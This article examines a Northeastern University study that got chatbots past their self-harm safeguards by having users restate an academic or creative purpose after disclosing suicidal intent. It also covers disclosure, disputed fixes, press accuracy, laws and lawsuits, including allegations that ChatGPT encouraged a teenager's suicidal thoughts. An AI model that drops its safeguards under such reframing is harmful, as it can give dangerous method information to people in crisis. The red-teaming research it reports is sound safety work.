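Schoene and Canca largely followed the software security practice of responsible disclosure, in which researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker before they publish and withhold details that would help someone exploit it. They left the specific prompts for their strongest attacks out of the public paper, and offered full transcripts only to researchers with approval from an institutional review board, a committee that reviews the ethics of research on people. They hoped to release the full paper once the companies had fixed the test cases. They don't say how much time the companies had before publication.

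This practice suits ordinary software better than chatbots. A programmer can usually fix a software flaw and show that the fix works. The weakness in the chatbots was a general tendency to go along with a new stated purpose, so a company could block the reported wording without removing the tendency. That makes it hard to tell when the problem is fixed and the full paper is safe to release.

Withholding the prompts also gave users only limited protection, because anyone who reads a summary of the study understands the basic idea. Withholding the chatbots' answers probably mattered more, because those answers could harm a reader in crisis who never opened a chatbot. News stories that describe suicide methods in detail can lead to further deaths, so reporting guidelines ask journalists to leave such details out. Some coverage of this study included more detail than a warning required.

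There was still a good case for publishing. Parents, teachers and clinicians needed to know that a chatbot might answer a request it had first refused, and they could learn this without seeing the prompts. Other researchers needed details of the method. Stamatis and colleagues could repeat the test in 2026 because Schoene and Canca had made part of theirs public. But as long as the strongest prompts stay private, most outsiders can't check whether newer chatbots withstand them.

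### Did the companies fix the failures?

On 31 July 2025, Northeastern University reported that Schoene and Canca had contacted the companies several times and received only automated acknowledgements. However, the Los Angeles Times reported, in a story that The Star republished, that the companies had changed their models to shut down talk of self-harm in response to the researchers' prompts.

Both accounts could be true, because a company can act on a report without replying to the people who sent it. The companies also update their models often, so the behaviour could have changed for unrelated reasons, or after the university had finished its article.

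The newspaper's account is hard to judge because it doesn't specify when the models changed, how many times anyone tried the prompts again, or whether the information came from the researchers, the companies or the newspaper's own test.

If a chatbot refused once when retested, that would be weak evidence that it had changed. Refusals in repeats of all six failed conversations would be stronger evidence, because with a failure rate of 50% and no change to the models, that would happen only once in 64 tries. This result would suggest that at least one chatbot had changed, but it would show little about any particular one, and it wouldn't show whether the chatbots could handle the same request in different words.

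In a version of the paper dated 10 September 2025, Schoene and Canca still described the issues as "in the process of being resolved", though they may have kept the sentence from an earlier draft. It is also unclear how they knew that anyone was resolving the issues if the companies had sent only automated replies.

OpenAI probably made a real improvement, since the 2026 replication found very few failures on the same scripts. That replication did not include Perplexity, so the newspaper's sentence is the main public evidence that Perplexity changed its product in response.

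Another case suggests that publishing a failure did not always lead to a quick fix. In early August 2025, Futurism reported that ChatGPT still gave an unsafe answer to a question that Stanford University researchers had used in a study nearly two months earlier. The user in that test showed signs of distress but stated no intent, which is harder to detect than the stated intent in the Northeastern scripts. But OpenAI had the exact wording, so blocking that one question should have been easy.

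An OpenAI spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company was working with mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT answers vulnerable users and recognises when they need more support or immediate help. In the newspaper's account, the spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied that OpenAI had changed anything because of the study. The story includes no statement from Google, Perplexity or Anthropic.

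The researchers told Northeastern University that they had also contacted the companies repeatedly about their 2026 follow-up and had yet to receive a response. The university's news office wrote to all the companies too and heard nothing before publication, so it quoted their existing public statements. In one from October 2025, OpenAI said it had made "meaningful progress" but had more to do.

This second silence is more worrying than the first because by 2026 the companies had shown that they could improve responses about suicide and self-harm, and the researchers were now reporting failures on other conditions. According to the university, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had clear policies on suicide and self-harm but had not explicitly extended them to many of those conditions. Schoene said the companies could do so and asked why they hadn't.

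### Press coverage

Journalists generally got the main finding right but were less accurate about which chatbots had failed.

The university's own article describes Pi as the only model that resisted, but the free version of ChatGPT also passed both test cases. The mistake may come from the paper, where Schoene and Canca call Pi the only model that provided nothing except contacts and resources for getting help. In the introduction, they incorrectly state that five of the six models failed, which would be true only if Pi were the sole success.

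Futurism correctly reported that free ChatGPT and Pi both kept refusing the self-harm requests, but it wrongly said that Microsoft had acquired Pi. Microsoft hired much of the staff of Pi's developer, Inflection AI, in 2024 but did not buy the company. Futurism also wrote that the chatbots failed "despite attempted safety updates", which the study can't show because Schoene and Canca did not compare models before and after an update. The article's main critic of the AI companies was Andy Kurtzig, the chief executive of Pearl.com, which sells a competing AI search engine that can bring human experts into a conversation. He therefore had a commercial interest in arguing that chatbots need human experts.

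The Los Angeles Times reported that Gemini gave an overview of ways people had died by suicide, which is hard to reconcile with Gemini's pass on the suicide test case. The newspaper may have confused that conversation with the one about self-harm, in which Gemini did give an overview of methods. Or it may have seen a different run, or the researchers may have marked the suicide conversation leniently.

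If the newspaper is right and the answer should have counted as a failure, the number of failed conversations rises from six to seven. The apparent difference between self-harm and suicide would then depend only on Claude's results, and it was already doubtful whether Claude failed on self-harm. Someone with access to the transcripts could probably settle this quickly.

TIME followed the paper closely and discussed its weaknesses as a policy proposal, including how easily users can hide their intent. But it named only ChatGPT and Perplexity and did not mention that any system had passed. It also repeated the researchers' statement that they could bypass the safeguards "reliably", without saying that the researchers had run each script once per system. TIME asked OpenAI and Perplexity for comment and printed no reply from either.

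The Los Angeles Times was the only one of the three to interview outside doctors about the findings. One was John Torous, who directs the digital psychiatry clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Harvard teaching hospital. Torous said nobody could guarantee that a generative AI system would be completely safe, and that the solution was to teach people what these tools are and are not. Such teaching would help many users, but it seems a weak protection for someone in a crisis.

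The other was Joel Stoddard, the psychiatrist who objected to leaving these decisions to companies. He also said that using a chatbot differs from looking something up because the chatbot gives cues that it is aware of the context. That makes the Northeastern result worse, because a user who has just disclosed a wish to die has some reason to believe that the chatbot takes this into account when it answers the next question. Neither doctor assessed how the researchers had run the test in the quotations the newspaper printed.

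### Did the study influence policy?

At least one document submitted to Congress cites the study. *Testimony of Marlynn Wei, M.D., J.D* (2025), the psychiatrist's written evidence to a House subcommittee on 18 November 2025, refers to it in a footnote on jailbreaking. Wei gave the example of a user who presents the request as creative writing, and added that some companies had introduced extra safeguards against this for teenagers but not for adults.

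This shows only that a witness had read the study. No law, bill analysis or regulator's report is known to cite the paper, though a footnote is easy to miss in a long legislative file. There is currently no good evidence that the study changed any law.

Schoene and Canca also wrote, incorrectly, that the United States had no policies, regulations or laws on the use of AI in mental health care. Utah had already passed such a law when the paper first appeared in July 2025, and Illinois had passed another by the September version.

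| State | Signed | What it covers | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | March 2025 | Chatbots that offer something like therapy | Tell users that they are talking to AI; limit advertising and the sale of health data |
| New York | May 2025 | AI companions | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Therapy services | Leave therapy and treatment decisions to licensed professionals |
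| California (SB 243) | October 2025 | Companion chatbots | Keep a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm; give extra protections to minors |

The laws in Utah and Illinois mainly concern products and services that people would take for therapy, so the mistake matters less than it might seem. They probably wouldn't cover a user who asks a general-purpose chatbot an academic question. Schoene and Canca's claim would have been much closer to the truth if they had limited it to general-purpose chatbots.

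The California law is closer to what the researchers tested. SB 243 requires chatbot platforms to have protocols to detect, remove and respond to expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Whether this covers ChatGPT is debatable, because the law's definition of a companion chatbot depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. The law also doesn't specify how long a disclosure should affect later answers, which was the central problem in the Northeastern test cases.

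Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, before the study came out, so the study can't have prompted the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee reviewed it that spring and cited several incidents in which users had harmed themselves or died by suicide. In an early analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also raised concerns about general-use models such as ChatGPT, particularly their tendency to flatter users and reinforce dangerous thoughts.

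### Lawsuits and federal pressure

In August 2025, the month after the university publicised the study, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had died by suicide in April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him advice about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them. In its court filing, OpenAI called the death tragic but denied responsibility.

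Other families have since made similar allegations. Axios' *Study* (2026) reported that by the end of August 2026, OpenAI, Google and other companies faced multiple lawsuits over people who had died by suicide after discussing it with AI systems. Florida had also sued OpenAI. These cases depend on what happened in particular conversations, often over a long period, and the Northeastern study provides no evidence about any of them.

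On 16 September 2025, three parents, a digital safety advocate and a mental health professional told a Senate subcommittee that chatbots needed some form of safety testing, according to IAPP's *Age content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots*. Sam Altman published OpenAI's plans for protecting teenagers the same day, and the company introduced parental controls on 29 September.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots five days before the hearing. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to explain how they test for harm to children and teenagers. The orders do not accuse the companies of breaking the law. Anthropic, Perplexity and Inflection AI were not among the seven.

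OpenAI announced its new protections within two months of the university's article, but also within weeks of a lawsuit, a federal inquiry and a Senate hearing, so the timing doesn't show which of these influenced the company. The lawsuit, which was over a child's death, probably mattered more than a paper about twelve test conversations. OpenAI had also been working on responses to self-harm since 2023.

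### Newer bills

A US Senate committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026, as Koch (2026) reported in *Hawley champions GUARD Act*. The version its sponsors introduced in October 2025 would have barred companies from offering AI companions to minors. That ban would not protect adults, and nothing in the Northeastern scripts indicated that the user was a child.

Virginia's legislature moved more slowly, sending two chatbot bills to its technology commission, JCOTS, for study in 2026. JCOTS's *Supplementary Report* (2026) recommends transparency rules that would support independent oversight, and a review of any new law's effects once it is in force. Transparency rules could have helped with the dispute over whether the companies fixed the 2025 failures, if they had required companies to record reported faults and what was done about them.

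California's proposed PAUSE Act is the closest to Canca's idea of a waiting period. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill would require operators of companion chatbots to have a system for handling "credible crisis expressions". According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026), the April version would require the operator to pause the chatbot and direct the user to the 988 lifeline after two such expressions within 72 hours. Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, a crisis care provider, sponsored the bill, and the board's staff recommended supporting it.

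Canca suggested delaying dangerous information, whereas the bill would pause the conversation. The pause could stop a harmful exchange and might lead some people to call a trained counsellor. It could also cut someone off just after they had disclosed how they felt, when, under OpenAI's rules, its models should stay in the conversation. A user who stated the wish once and then gave an academic purpose might never trigger the pause.
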